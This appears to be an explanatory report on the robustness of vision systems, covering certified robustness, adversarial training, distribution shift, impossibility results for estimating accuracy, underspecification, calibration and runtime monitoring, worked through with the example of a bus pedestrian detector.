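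Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee then holds with a high probability that the user chooses. If every copy gets the same label, about 690 copies are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. On a bus, the network would have to run hundreds of times for each video frame.

Cohen and colleagues report these approximate results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within the given radius.

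| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. If a printed patch turned 1,000 pixels from black to white, the change would have a length of about 32, more than ten times the largest radius in the table. Cohen and colleagues also proved that votes under Gaussian noise cannot by themselves guarantee anything beyond R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about the method.

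The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that tests its ordinary detector on noisy images and finds it right 99% of the time has no certificate for that detector. The original image could be close to a small region of misclassified inputs that random noise almost never hits. Voting removes the influence of such regions, but the ordinary detector runs only once per image and remains vulnerable to them.

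Even where the guarantee applies, it covers the stability of the answer but not its correctness. If the smoothed classifier labels a pedestrian in fog as a signpost, that wrong label may be provably stable.

### Experiments that measured both kinds of robustness

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and varied the width of a narrow layer just before the output. A narrower layer has to represent the classes along overlapping directions, so a change meant to affect one class also affects others. They measured each network's accuracy on the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and under white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

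| Width of the layer, in numbers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Accuracy under corruption fell by 27 points as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack fell by about 2. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack is not simply due to too little capacity. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because accuracy under attack was already so low that it had little room to fall. Even so, a buyer who chose the widest network over the narrowest would have gained much more accuracy under corruption than under attack.

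Another of their tests used a large CLIP model and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They selected photographs that the model classified correctly and that an attack could make it misclassify, so the attack reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0%. With random noise instead of the attack, the model still classified 98% of them correctly.

In models that do more than classify, robustness to corruptions also does not ensure robustness to attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluates 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors under attacks and corruptions, and scores each model by its worst result in each category. For segmentation, ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255 made nearly every model fail completely, so attack scores varied too little for corruption scores to predict them. Under ℓ2 attacks, models that handled corruptions better also tended to handle attacks better, but the relation was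 not strong. The paper concludes that developers have to work on each kind of robustness deliberately.

Some research uses the word "attack" more loosely. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under six kinds of "black-box attack". These were random perturbations, two sorts of geometric mask, inserted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and the drawings and other renditions of ImageNet-R. Most are fixed changes that the researchers applied to every model, without searching for the change that would defeat a particular one. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on average on only 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the attacks, which is good evidence that it can handle unusual images but hardly any evidence that it could withstand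 an adversary.

The study has useful results on corruption-like changes. The failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a 10-point improvement from data alone would take around 1,500 times as many images. It may take even more, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so part of the 3.2-point drop may be due to model size.

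Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained three networks on pictures covered with geometric masks. This helped the networks cope with masks of new shapes but not new colours, so an attacker could get past the defence by changing the colours. Six people, who each saw 25 pictures per difficulty level, averaged more than 93% accuracy even with the heaviest masks.

### What training against attacks achieves

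Developers can also defend a model directly through adversarial training, in which they attack the model while training it and add the altered images, with the correct labels, to the training data. On the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% under attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A 2018 model that helped to establish adversarial training scores 44.04% under attack. The leading model scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

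The newest entries on that list date from 2024, and Muthukumar and colleagues describe progress on RobustBench as having plateaued. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model classifies 42.66% of images correctly under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reached 71.0% on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attack by training a model with a billion parameters on a billion images.

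All of these scores are upper limits. Calculating the true worst case is impractical for a large network, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, and counts the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but AutoAttack can miss failures. The *RobustBench* paper explains that the organisers therefore invite outsiders to try attacks tailored to each defence. These attacks have lowered several scores, including one from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. Corruption scores do not have this problem, because the tester can run every image in the benchmark.

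Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. On ImageNet, defended models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than undefended ones with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the average gap was 14.0 points across the ten models for which the paper had an undefended result from exactly the same architecture. The gap is small for the leading CIFAR-10 model, but its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images to achieve this.

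Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that it improved the average corruption score on CIFAR-10, particularly with blur, but made the network worse in fog and low contrast. At the highest contrast severity, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. A bus company that trained its detector to resist tiny changes could therefore increase the detector's miss rate in fog, one of the four conditions in the company's claim.

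A model's robustness to attack can also change under distribution shift. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 defended models on shifted images and against attacks not used in their training. The table shows the results for the model that best resisted the familiar attack on unshifted CIFAR-10 images.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.2% |
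| Shifted | None | 76.0% |
| Ordinary | Same kind as in training | 70.7% |
| Shifted | Same kind as in training | 44.4% |
| Ordinary | Six unfamiliar kinds (average) | 35.8% |

Across the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under attack was 18 points lower on average for shifted images and 30 points lower for foggy ones. With Gaussian noise the average drop was only 9 points, but one training method lost 46. A company that tests its detector against attacks on clear days should therefore expect attacks to succeed more often in fog.

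Li, Wang and colleagues also found a counterpart to accuracy on the line. Under many shifts, models' resistance to attack on shifted images rose nearly linearly with their resistance on ordinary images. They used this relation to predict that existing methods would reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet photographs. But a model's resistance to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes poorly predicted its resistance to other kinds of change, such as colour shifts or small distortions of shape. Physical attacks, in which somebody alters an object in front of the camera, are rarely small by either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 measure.

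### Attacks in front of the camera

There is some evidence that physical attacks work on products already in use. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes road tests of the sign recognition in production cars from leading brands. The researchers placed specially designed images in front of each car or beside its path and drove past ten times per scenario. An attack counted as a success if the car's display showed the intended sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. Overall, 97% of attacks succeeded.

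The test was small, and the researchers ran it on a sunny afternoon. It measured what appeared on a display, not whether a car braked, and reading signs is a different task from finding people. Still, these were finished commercial systems, and the researchers did not need to touch the cars' software.

### Deployments without an attacker

Many developers would reply that nobody is going to attack their system, and sometimes they are right. A hospital laboratory that photographs its own microscope slides controls everything the camera sees, and its staff gain nothing from a wrong result. In content moderation, which Zimmerli and colleagues mention, attacks are likely because the people who upload forbidden pictures benefit if the filter fails.

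The buses are somewhere in between. Anyone can step in front of the camera, but pedestrians have good reason to want the bus to detect them. A prankster is more likely to put up a poster that makes buses brake for a person who isn't there, and the company's trust claim doesn't cover false alarms. The detector could also miss people without anyone intending to attack the buses. If someone sold jackets with a pattern designed to defeat surveillance cameras, and the pattern also worked against the bus detector, the wearers would be in danger without knowing it.

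To support the claim that there is no attacker, the company would need to show who can put objects in front of the cameras or access the images, and what those people would gain from an error. It should also find out whether outsiders can buy the same detector to practise on, and whether a driver or another sensor would catch the error.

Based on this analysis, the company would probably ignore the small pixel changes that most benchmarks test. An attacker can make those changes only by gaining access to the digital image between the camera and the detector, and someone with that access could replace the whole picture. Ordinary computer security is the right protection against such access. Resisting small pixel changes would not justify a higher miss rate in fog.

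Small changes can still do harm without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested one ImageNet network on photographs with severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published copies of the same test, which were saved as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference. The bus company should therefore test its detector on images compressed the same way as those on the bus.

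If the company can't rule out physical attacks, it can hire a team to attempt them. The team would get a fixed amount of time, a budget for printed materials and perhaps a copy of the detector, and would try to make the detector miss people on a closed road. The company can then report the miss rate under the team's best attack as what an attacker with those resources could achieve. If every attempt fails, the result depends on the team's skill, so the company should publish the team's time, budget and access with the result, and repeat the exercise when better attacks appear.

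## What cannot be known in advance about unmodelled shifts

Engineers who plan a detector's weather tests can test only the conditions they think of, just as a team of hired attackers can try only the attacks its members think of. Yet the bus company's claim that the detector can be trusted depends on r_u, the miss rate in conditions that no test represented, which the company would like to estimate before the buses run.

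A test measures a detector's miss rate on images like those in the test. Suppose a person detector passes a test covering 40 conditions. A second detector could give the same output on every image from those conditions but miss everyone in an inflatable costume, while the first detects them. Their test reports would be identical, so the company couldn't use them to determine which detector it has. Adding costumes to the test would distinguish these two, but another pair could agree in all 41 conditions and differ in a 42nd.

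Adding tests helps predict performance in conditions that resemble the tested ones. A detector that works in fog at visibilities of 200 and 100 metres will probably work at 150, because the image changes little in between. Low sun on wet tarmac changes the image in a different way, so results in fog give little idea of how the detector will perform in those conditions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, expresses the problem as a worst case:

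R_OOD(f) = maximum over environments e in E_test of R_e(f)

If the set of environments where a model might be used is too large, it includes environments with arbitrary labels, and no model can keep its worst-case error low across the whole set. Somebody therefore has to decide which environments are plausible before any guarantee is possible.

### Two worlds with the same data

Once the buses are running, their cameras will record many unlabelled images. Estimating accuracy from these images would save the cost of labelling them, but no method can do this reliably without further assumptions.

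Suppose the company has its labelled training images and a million unlabelled images from the buses. In 1,000 of the unlabelled images, an upright shape wrapped in silver foil stands beside the road. Nothing like it appears in the training data, and the detector reports no pedestrian. The shapes could be runners in foil blankets after a race, in which case the detector has missed a person in all 1,000 images, or they could be young trees wrapped against frost, in which case it has missed nobody.

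An estimation method receives the same detector, labelled images and unlabelled images in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both. Any answer is therefore off by at least 500 misses in at least one world. For example, an answer of zero is off by 1,000 in world A, and an answer of 500 is off by 500 in both worlds.

The argument only covers estimates made without labels. An engineer who looks at the pictures can often tell a runner from a tree, but doing so labels the pictures, and there are no such pictures before the buses run.

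Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar result for algorithms that learn from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. In one of their examples, the data points are arranged like the marks on a ruler. The training examples are on the odd-numbered marks and all have the label 0. The deployment examples are on the even-numbered marks, which all have the label 1 in one possible world and 0 in the other. Whatever rule an algorithm produces, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it gets at least half the marks wrong in one of them. Both worlds satisfy the assumption of covariate shift, because within each world no mark changes its label between training and deployment, so that assumption alone cannot guarantee a low error rate in deployment.

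Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, extended the argument from learning to measuring accuracy. They showed that even with perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the unlabelled deployment images, one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if further assumptions fix the probability of each label given the image, P(Y | X), in deployment.

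An invented example shows how much the assumed type of shift matters. Suppose that in dense fog the camera records only tall and short blobs. In the labelled data, half the blobs are pedestrians, and 80% of pedestrians and 20% of other objects look tall. The detector reports every tall blob as a pedestrian, so it misses 20% of pedestrians. On the buses, 680 of every 1,000 blobs are tall, up from 500. This could be a covariate shift, or a label shift in the sense Garg and colleagues use, where the share of pedestrians changes but their appearance does not.

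| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 80% of tall blobs and 20% of short blobs are pedestrians | 80% of pedestrians and 20% of other objects look tall |
| Pedestrians per 1,000 blobs | 608 | 800 |
| Pedestrians missed | 64 | 160 |
| Miss rate | 10.5% | 20% |

The unlabelled blobs fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for data that follow two overlapping bell curves. The two assumptions there give different error rates for every classifier, so no method can be right under both.

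### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

If the shift is a covariate shift and the labelled data include every kind of image the buses encounter, the company can reweight its old results. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 pedestrians in 10,000 in clear weather and 3 in 10,000 in fog. If fog accounts for 10% of encounters in the labelled data and 40% on a new route, the estimated miss rate rises from 0.75 to 1.5 in 10,000. But reweighting cannot account for the foil shapes, because the labelled data contain none.

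The company can partly check this overlap by searching the new images for unfamiliar ones, although detectors of unfamiliar input make mistakes. Without new labels, it can't check that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, an assumption that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as common among estimation methods. Overlap is also hard to define for photographs. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so the company has to compare features such as fog density, and it might leave out one that matters. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

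Another approach assumes that the new images are not too far from the training images. An earlier theorem, which Ben-David and colleagues restate, gives the bound

|deployment error − training-source error| ≤ d + λ

Here d measures how well rules of a chosen type can separate training images from deployment images, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule of the same type achieves on both. The company can estimate d from unlabelled images, but it needs deployment labels to estimate λ. In the ruler example, d is tiny and λ is close to 1. The bound can also be useless when the model works well. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a toy example in which a single pixel that flips between training and test makes such bounds uninformative.

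Practical methods rely on looser assumptions. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses labelled data from the training source to set a confidence threshold so that the share of images scoring below it equals the model's error rate. ATC then predicts that the error rate on new images is the share scoring below the same threshold. For one network, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average for natural shifts of ImageNet. In a test called Living-17, they were off by 4.2 points on altered images of familiar kinds of animal, and the error was largest, at 11.4 points, when the kinds of animal were new. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that confidence stops tracking accuracy reliably under shift, and that estimates based on agreement between predictions can rise even when the predictions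 are consistently wrong.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) presents a method for finding a cautious upper bound on a classifier's error instead of a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg train a simple second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on training images and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment images. If no critic can disagree much, they infer that the original classifier's error is low. Across 11 vision datasets, and leaving out one family of training methods, the true error was at or below the bound in 99% of cases, but at or below the prediction from average thresholded confidence (ATC) in only 30%. The bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC's prediction.

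This is good evidence that the critic method works on benchmark shifts. But the method assumes that the critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the true labels do, and Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, sampling error aside, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The company could confirm it only by labelling deployment images, which would give it the error rate directly. Sampling error is also a serious problem at very low error rates. By their formula, the company would need about 750 million images from each source to reduce the sampling term alone to 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

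If the company can't defend any assumption about the shift, it needs labelled images from the new setting. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a related problem, in which a labelled sample provides information that unlabelled images can't. For the buses, such a sample would cover only the conditions that arose while the company was collecting it.

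### Equally accurate networks that fail differently

The two-worlds argument keeps the detector fixed and varies the world, but the detector can also vary while the world stays the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those data don't determine which of the models the developers get.

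To test for this, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's random starting values and other chance elements of training. They did 50 runs for ResNet-50 and 30 for BiT, a larger network for which they repeated only the final stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

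| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy among the 50 ResNet-50 networks was 24 times as large as on ordinary ones. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks would be about 11 percentage points apart, a difference that could not be seen in their accuracy on ordinary images. The effect was much smaller on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet. Pairs of ResNet-50s still gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes, although in many of these disagreements both labels must have been wrong.

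A network's result on one corruption was also a poor predictor of its result on another. The correlations were weak, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores came from models that differed greatly in general ability, whereas these near-identical networks hardly did, so the two findings need not conflict. A company that trains its detector ten times and keeps the copy that does best in fog has little reason to expect that copy to do best in glare.

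D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models that graded retinal photographs and differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The set from the new camera type had only 287 photographs, but a statistical test suggested its small size did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

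Evidence from stress tests therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested. If the bus company's supplier retrains the detector, the company should repeat the tests, even if the training data and the accuracy on ordinary images have not changed.

### A logical limit on robustness

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses formal logic to argue that four attractive principles about robustness and trustworthiness conflict. Let φ be a behaviour of a model, such as reporting a pedestrian. The model shows φ robustly on an input if it shows φ on all relevantly similar inputs. The proof leaves "trustworthy" undefined and assumes classical logic, a few basic rules for reasoning about robustness, and these principles:

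- Factivity: if the model shows φ robustly on an input, it shows φ on that input.
- Robustness: if φ is trustworthy, the model shows φ robustly wherever it shows φ.
- Countermodels: if φ is trustworthy and the model does not show it on some input, there is an input on which the model robustly does not show φ.
- Moore-closure: if φ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour "φ, or robustly not φ".

Together they imply that if the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on even one input similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all inputs similar to the given input. A trustworthy behaviour would then have no decision boundary, which Hornischer calls triviality.

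In the simplest case, two images count as "similar" if they are within a fixed distance of each other. Suppose a series of realistic images leads from a pedestrian to a lamp post, with each image within that distance of the next. If the detector reports a pedestrian in the first image and its reports are always robust, it also reports one in the second. The same reasoning applies to each later image, including the lamp post. A detector with trustworthy reports would therefore report a pedestrian in every image of the series or in none.

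The general proof doesn't need such a series. Suppose φ is trustworthy and the model shows it on an input similar to s but not on s. Then the behaviour "φ, or robustly not φ" is false on s. That behaviour is trustworthy by Moore-closure, so by Countermodels it is robustly false on some input. On that input, the model would both robustly lack φ and not robustly lack φ, which is a contradiction.

Hornischer does not conclude that trustworthy AI is impossible. A fixed distance satisfies all four principles, so it is too strict for most tasks. If each input can have its own distance, however small, Countermodels fails and the triviality disappears, but typical neural-network classifiers then count as robust however badly trained they are. The third option requires the behaviour on a large enough share of randomly chosen similar inputs. It can also avoid triviality by giving up Countermodels,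 and Hornischer considers it promising but unfinished.

The theorem does not refute the bus company's trust claim, because the claim allows a small failure rate and so does not require the Robustness principle. A detector can have a sharp boundary between people and lamp posts and still meet the claim if few encounters fall near that boundary. The theorem is also about whether outputs are stable, not whether they are correct, and it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

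Hornischer's framework can also be applied to operating conditions. Suppose a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If fog thickens in small steps until nothing is visible, this must stop being true at some step, and just before that step it is true but not robust. The company should therefore leave a margin. If the detector passes at visibilities down to 80 metres, for example, the company might approve it only down to 100. This works for conditions that the company can measure, such as visibility, but not for conditions that nobody has thought of.

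### What success elsewhere is worth

A developer could accept these results but object that they set an impossible standard. Nobody can prove that a new bridge will survive every future storm, yet people reasonably cross bridges. World A and world B are both possible, but one may be more probable than the other. If a detector trained on varied images has worked in snow, glare, dust and a dozen unfamiliar cities, that is evidence about how it will perform in the next unexpected condition, and no engineering discipline has a better kind of evidence.

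Rosenfeld and Garg defend a version of this reasoning. Nobody chooses the true labels to defeat the classifier, and if the labels were as bad as possible for it, its accuracy would be exactly 0%, which does not happen in practice. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the training labels implies a low error on the new images, they think a low error is more likely than a very complex true rule. This is a good reason to dismiss bizarre labellings such as the alternating marks on the ruler, but it doesn't settle the foil example, where "these are people" and "these are trees" are equally simple.

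In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky raise the old philosophical objection that induction can't justify itself without circularity. Whoever deploys a model predicts that its next environment will resemble the tested ones, and past success supports this prediction only if the future resembles the past. As a fallback, they recommend meta-induction, which combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those with better records. Its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n), where m is the number of methods and n the number of rounds so far. With five methods and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 23 percentage points, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. But the guarantee is relative to the best available method, which might itself be bad, and it requires feedback after every round.

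The philosophical objection applies equally to bridges, so it isn't a special reason to distrust vision systems. Bridge engineers, however, have a well-tested theory of which untested loads are like the tested ones. They can calculate the stress in a beam from a few measurable quantities and add a safety factor. The developer is right that induction is all anyone has, but it is weaker for vision systems because nobody has a comparable theory of which visual conditions are alike for a neural network. Agnihotri and colleagues found, for example, that synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

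Success under tested shifts is better evidence about an untested one when engineers know how the conditions are similar. If they can show that a pedestrian detector relies on body shape rather than on kerbs and crossings, they have a reason to expect it to work on a motorway. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) formalises such reasoning by computing worst-case error bounds for an unseen setting from assumptions about how it is related to the known ones. Success is also stronger evidence when the tested conditions differed from one another and from the training data, and when the developers had not seen them while building the detector. It is weaker evidence if the detector has since been retrained, or if somebody is choosing the next condition to make it fail.

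*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for new settings that requires enough training settings as well as enough images from each. The new setting must also come from the same distribution as the training settings. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) considers the related requirement of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and therefore a weak basis for a guarantee.

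In the earlier example, where one encounter in a thousand was unmodelled, the bus company's claim required r_u to be no more than about 5%. Testing this would take roughly 60 unfamiliar conditions, if the company could draw them at random in proportion to how often buses meet them. If the detector missed almost nobody in any of the 60, the company could be 95% confident that at most 5% of unfamiliar encounters occur in conditions where the detector fails. Even if it missed everyone in those conditions, r_u would be about 5%. More images from the same 60 conditions would not improve this figure.

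A target of 60 conditions is demanding but not absurd, and far easier to reach than a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in every unfamiliar condition. But the conditions must be drawn at random, and nobody has a list of unforeseen conditions to draw from. The company could ask outsiders to choose the conditions, or test them in the order they turn up on the road. Before each test, its engineers could also write down the miss rate they expect. If their forecasts are repeatedly too optimistic, the company has evidence that it judges poorly which conditions are alike, and it should assume a higher r_u.

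## Whether a model signals when it is likely to be wrong

The bus company can't measure r_u, the miss rate in unmodelled conditions, before the buses run, but it may be able to tolerate a high one. A detector that misses many people in dense fog does little harm if the system recognises the fog in time for the driver to take over or the bus to stop. The component that does this, called a runtime monitor, runs alongside the model and checks for signs that the model's output is unreliable, such as low confidence, an unfamiliar image or a dirty lens.

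In the earlier example, a million encounters produced about 50 misses in modelled conditions and 200 in unmodelled ones, and the company's limit was 100. Suppose the driver always sees the pedestrian once warned. A monitor that warned the driver in time about just over three-quarters of the unmodelled misses would bring the total below the limit, even if it caught none of the modelled ones. The company would have to reword its claim to cover the detector, monitor and driver together, and to count a miss only when the detector does not report the pedestrian and the monitor does not warn the driver in time.

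This target is much easier to test than a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. If the company could draw unmodelled misses at random and the monitor gave a timely warning in all of the first 11, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor catches more than 75% of them. The difficulty is drawing them at random, as with the 60 unfamiliar conditions.

### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest warning sign is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

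p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p_k is the probability for label k, and the sum runs over all labels. Researchers usually treat the highest probability as the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

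ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. The table shows invented results for 1,000 foggy images, of which the model gets 100 wrong. Real tests usually have ten or more bins, but two are enough to show the calculation.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Errors | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 800 | 99% | 20 | 97.5% | 1.5 points |
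| Lower confidence | 200 | 85% | 80 | 60% | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.2 percentage points. The model is overconfident in both bins, but much more so in the lower one.

Like other averages, the ECE can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the images in a test set are clear and half are foggy, and a model assigns 90% confidence to every prediction but is right on 98% of the clear images and 82% of the foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero, yet its confidence is 8 points too low in clear weather and 8 points too high in fog. The company should therefore calculate the ECE separately for each condition.

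### Passing doubtful images to somebody else

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other images to a person or a safe fallback. Of the 1,000 foggy images in the table, the system could reject the 200 in the lower bin. These contain 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 errors would remain among 800 images and the error rate would fall from 10% to 2.5%. An uninformative monitor that rejected 200 images at random would remove only about 20 errors, leaving the error rate at about 10%.

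A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for identifying likely errors. If it gave every foggy image 90% confidence, its ECE on these images would be zero, but its confidence would provide no basis for choosing which 200 to reject. The model in the table has a worse ECE but is far more useful to a monitor, because its errors are concentrated among its less confident answers. Calibration matters more if the braking system uses the probability itself, for example to weigh the risk of hitting somebody against the risk of braking suddenly.

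The 2.5% error rate covers only the images that the system keeps. If the driver gets 10 of the 200 rejected images wrong, the overall error rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The model was right on 120 of the rejected images, so the driver would step in more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. A lower threshold would reduce these interruptions but let more errors through. A fair comparison of two monitors therefore uses the same rejection rate for both.

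Pedestrian detection has a difficulty that image classification doesn't. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, that person has no confidence score, so a monitor that uses only box scores can't flag the miss. The company would also need a check on the whole scene, such as an estimate of how far the camera can see.

### How calibration changes under shift

Developers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. They choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out images. If there are only two labels and their scores differ by 4, the model's confidence is 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. If the model is right on 88% of clear images with that difference in scores, T = 2 is the right correction for them.

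The same correction may not work in fog. The model might be right on only 70% of foggy images with a score difference of 4, and the system would still report 88% confidence. Temperature scaling also leaves the highest-scoring label unchanged, so the model makes the same errors. With only two labels, it doesn't change which images have the lowest confidence either, so a monitor that rejects the least confident 20% would reject the same images as before.

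In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration methods become less effective under distribution shift. Later work shows that the size of the problem depends on the model. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared the calibration of 83 versions of CLIP with that of 127 other ImageNet classifiers, using ordinary ImageNet photographs and six shifted sets, including sketches, other renditions and objects in unusual settings.

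An earlier study had suggested that CLIP models were well calibrated for their accuracy. Tu and colleagues found that they were not always better calibrated than other classifiers, and that the source and amount of training data affected calibration. After temperature scaling with T chosen on ordinary images, CLIP's confidence remained reasonably reliable under shift, and more so than that of the other groups. Correcting a model's confidence on ordinary images can therefore still help in new conditions, but the company would have to check this on labelled images from those conditions.

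### Errors that come with more confidence

A monitor based on confidence works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong. Softmax doesn't ensure this, because it compares the labels' scores with one another and ignores how strong the evidence is overall. In the invented example below, a detector classifies an upright shape as a pedestrian or a signpost. The shape is a pedestrian in every row.

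| Image | Pedestrian score | Signpost score | Answer and confidence | Uncertainty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 4 | Pedestrian, 73% | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Light fog | 1 | 1.5 | Signpost, 62% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Dense fog | 1 | 4 | Signpost, 95% | 0.28 | 0.95 |

In dense fog the signpost score is the same as in the clear image. The evidence for a pedestrian has disappeared, perhaps because the fog hides the person's legs, and that alone raises the confidence in "signpost" to 95%. A monitor that rejected answers below 70% would catch the error in light fog but accept the one in dense fog.

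The last two columns use measures from *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025). Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, rescaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means it is spread evenly. Mismatch is the distance between the model's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sui and colleagues measure the two separately because a model that becomes less certain as the image gets worse may be lowering its confidence appropriately, or it may have lost the ability to tell the answers apart.

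The Robustness Alignment Score combines the changes. It falls as the mismatch rises, with an extra penalty if uncertainty falls at the same time. Compared with the clear image, the error in light fog scores −0.35 and the error in dense fog scores −1.07.

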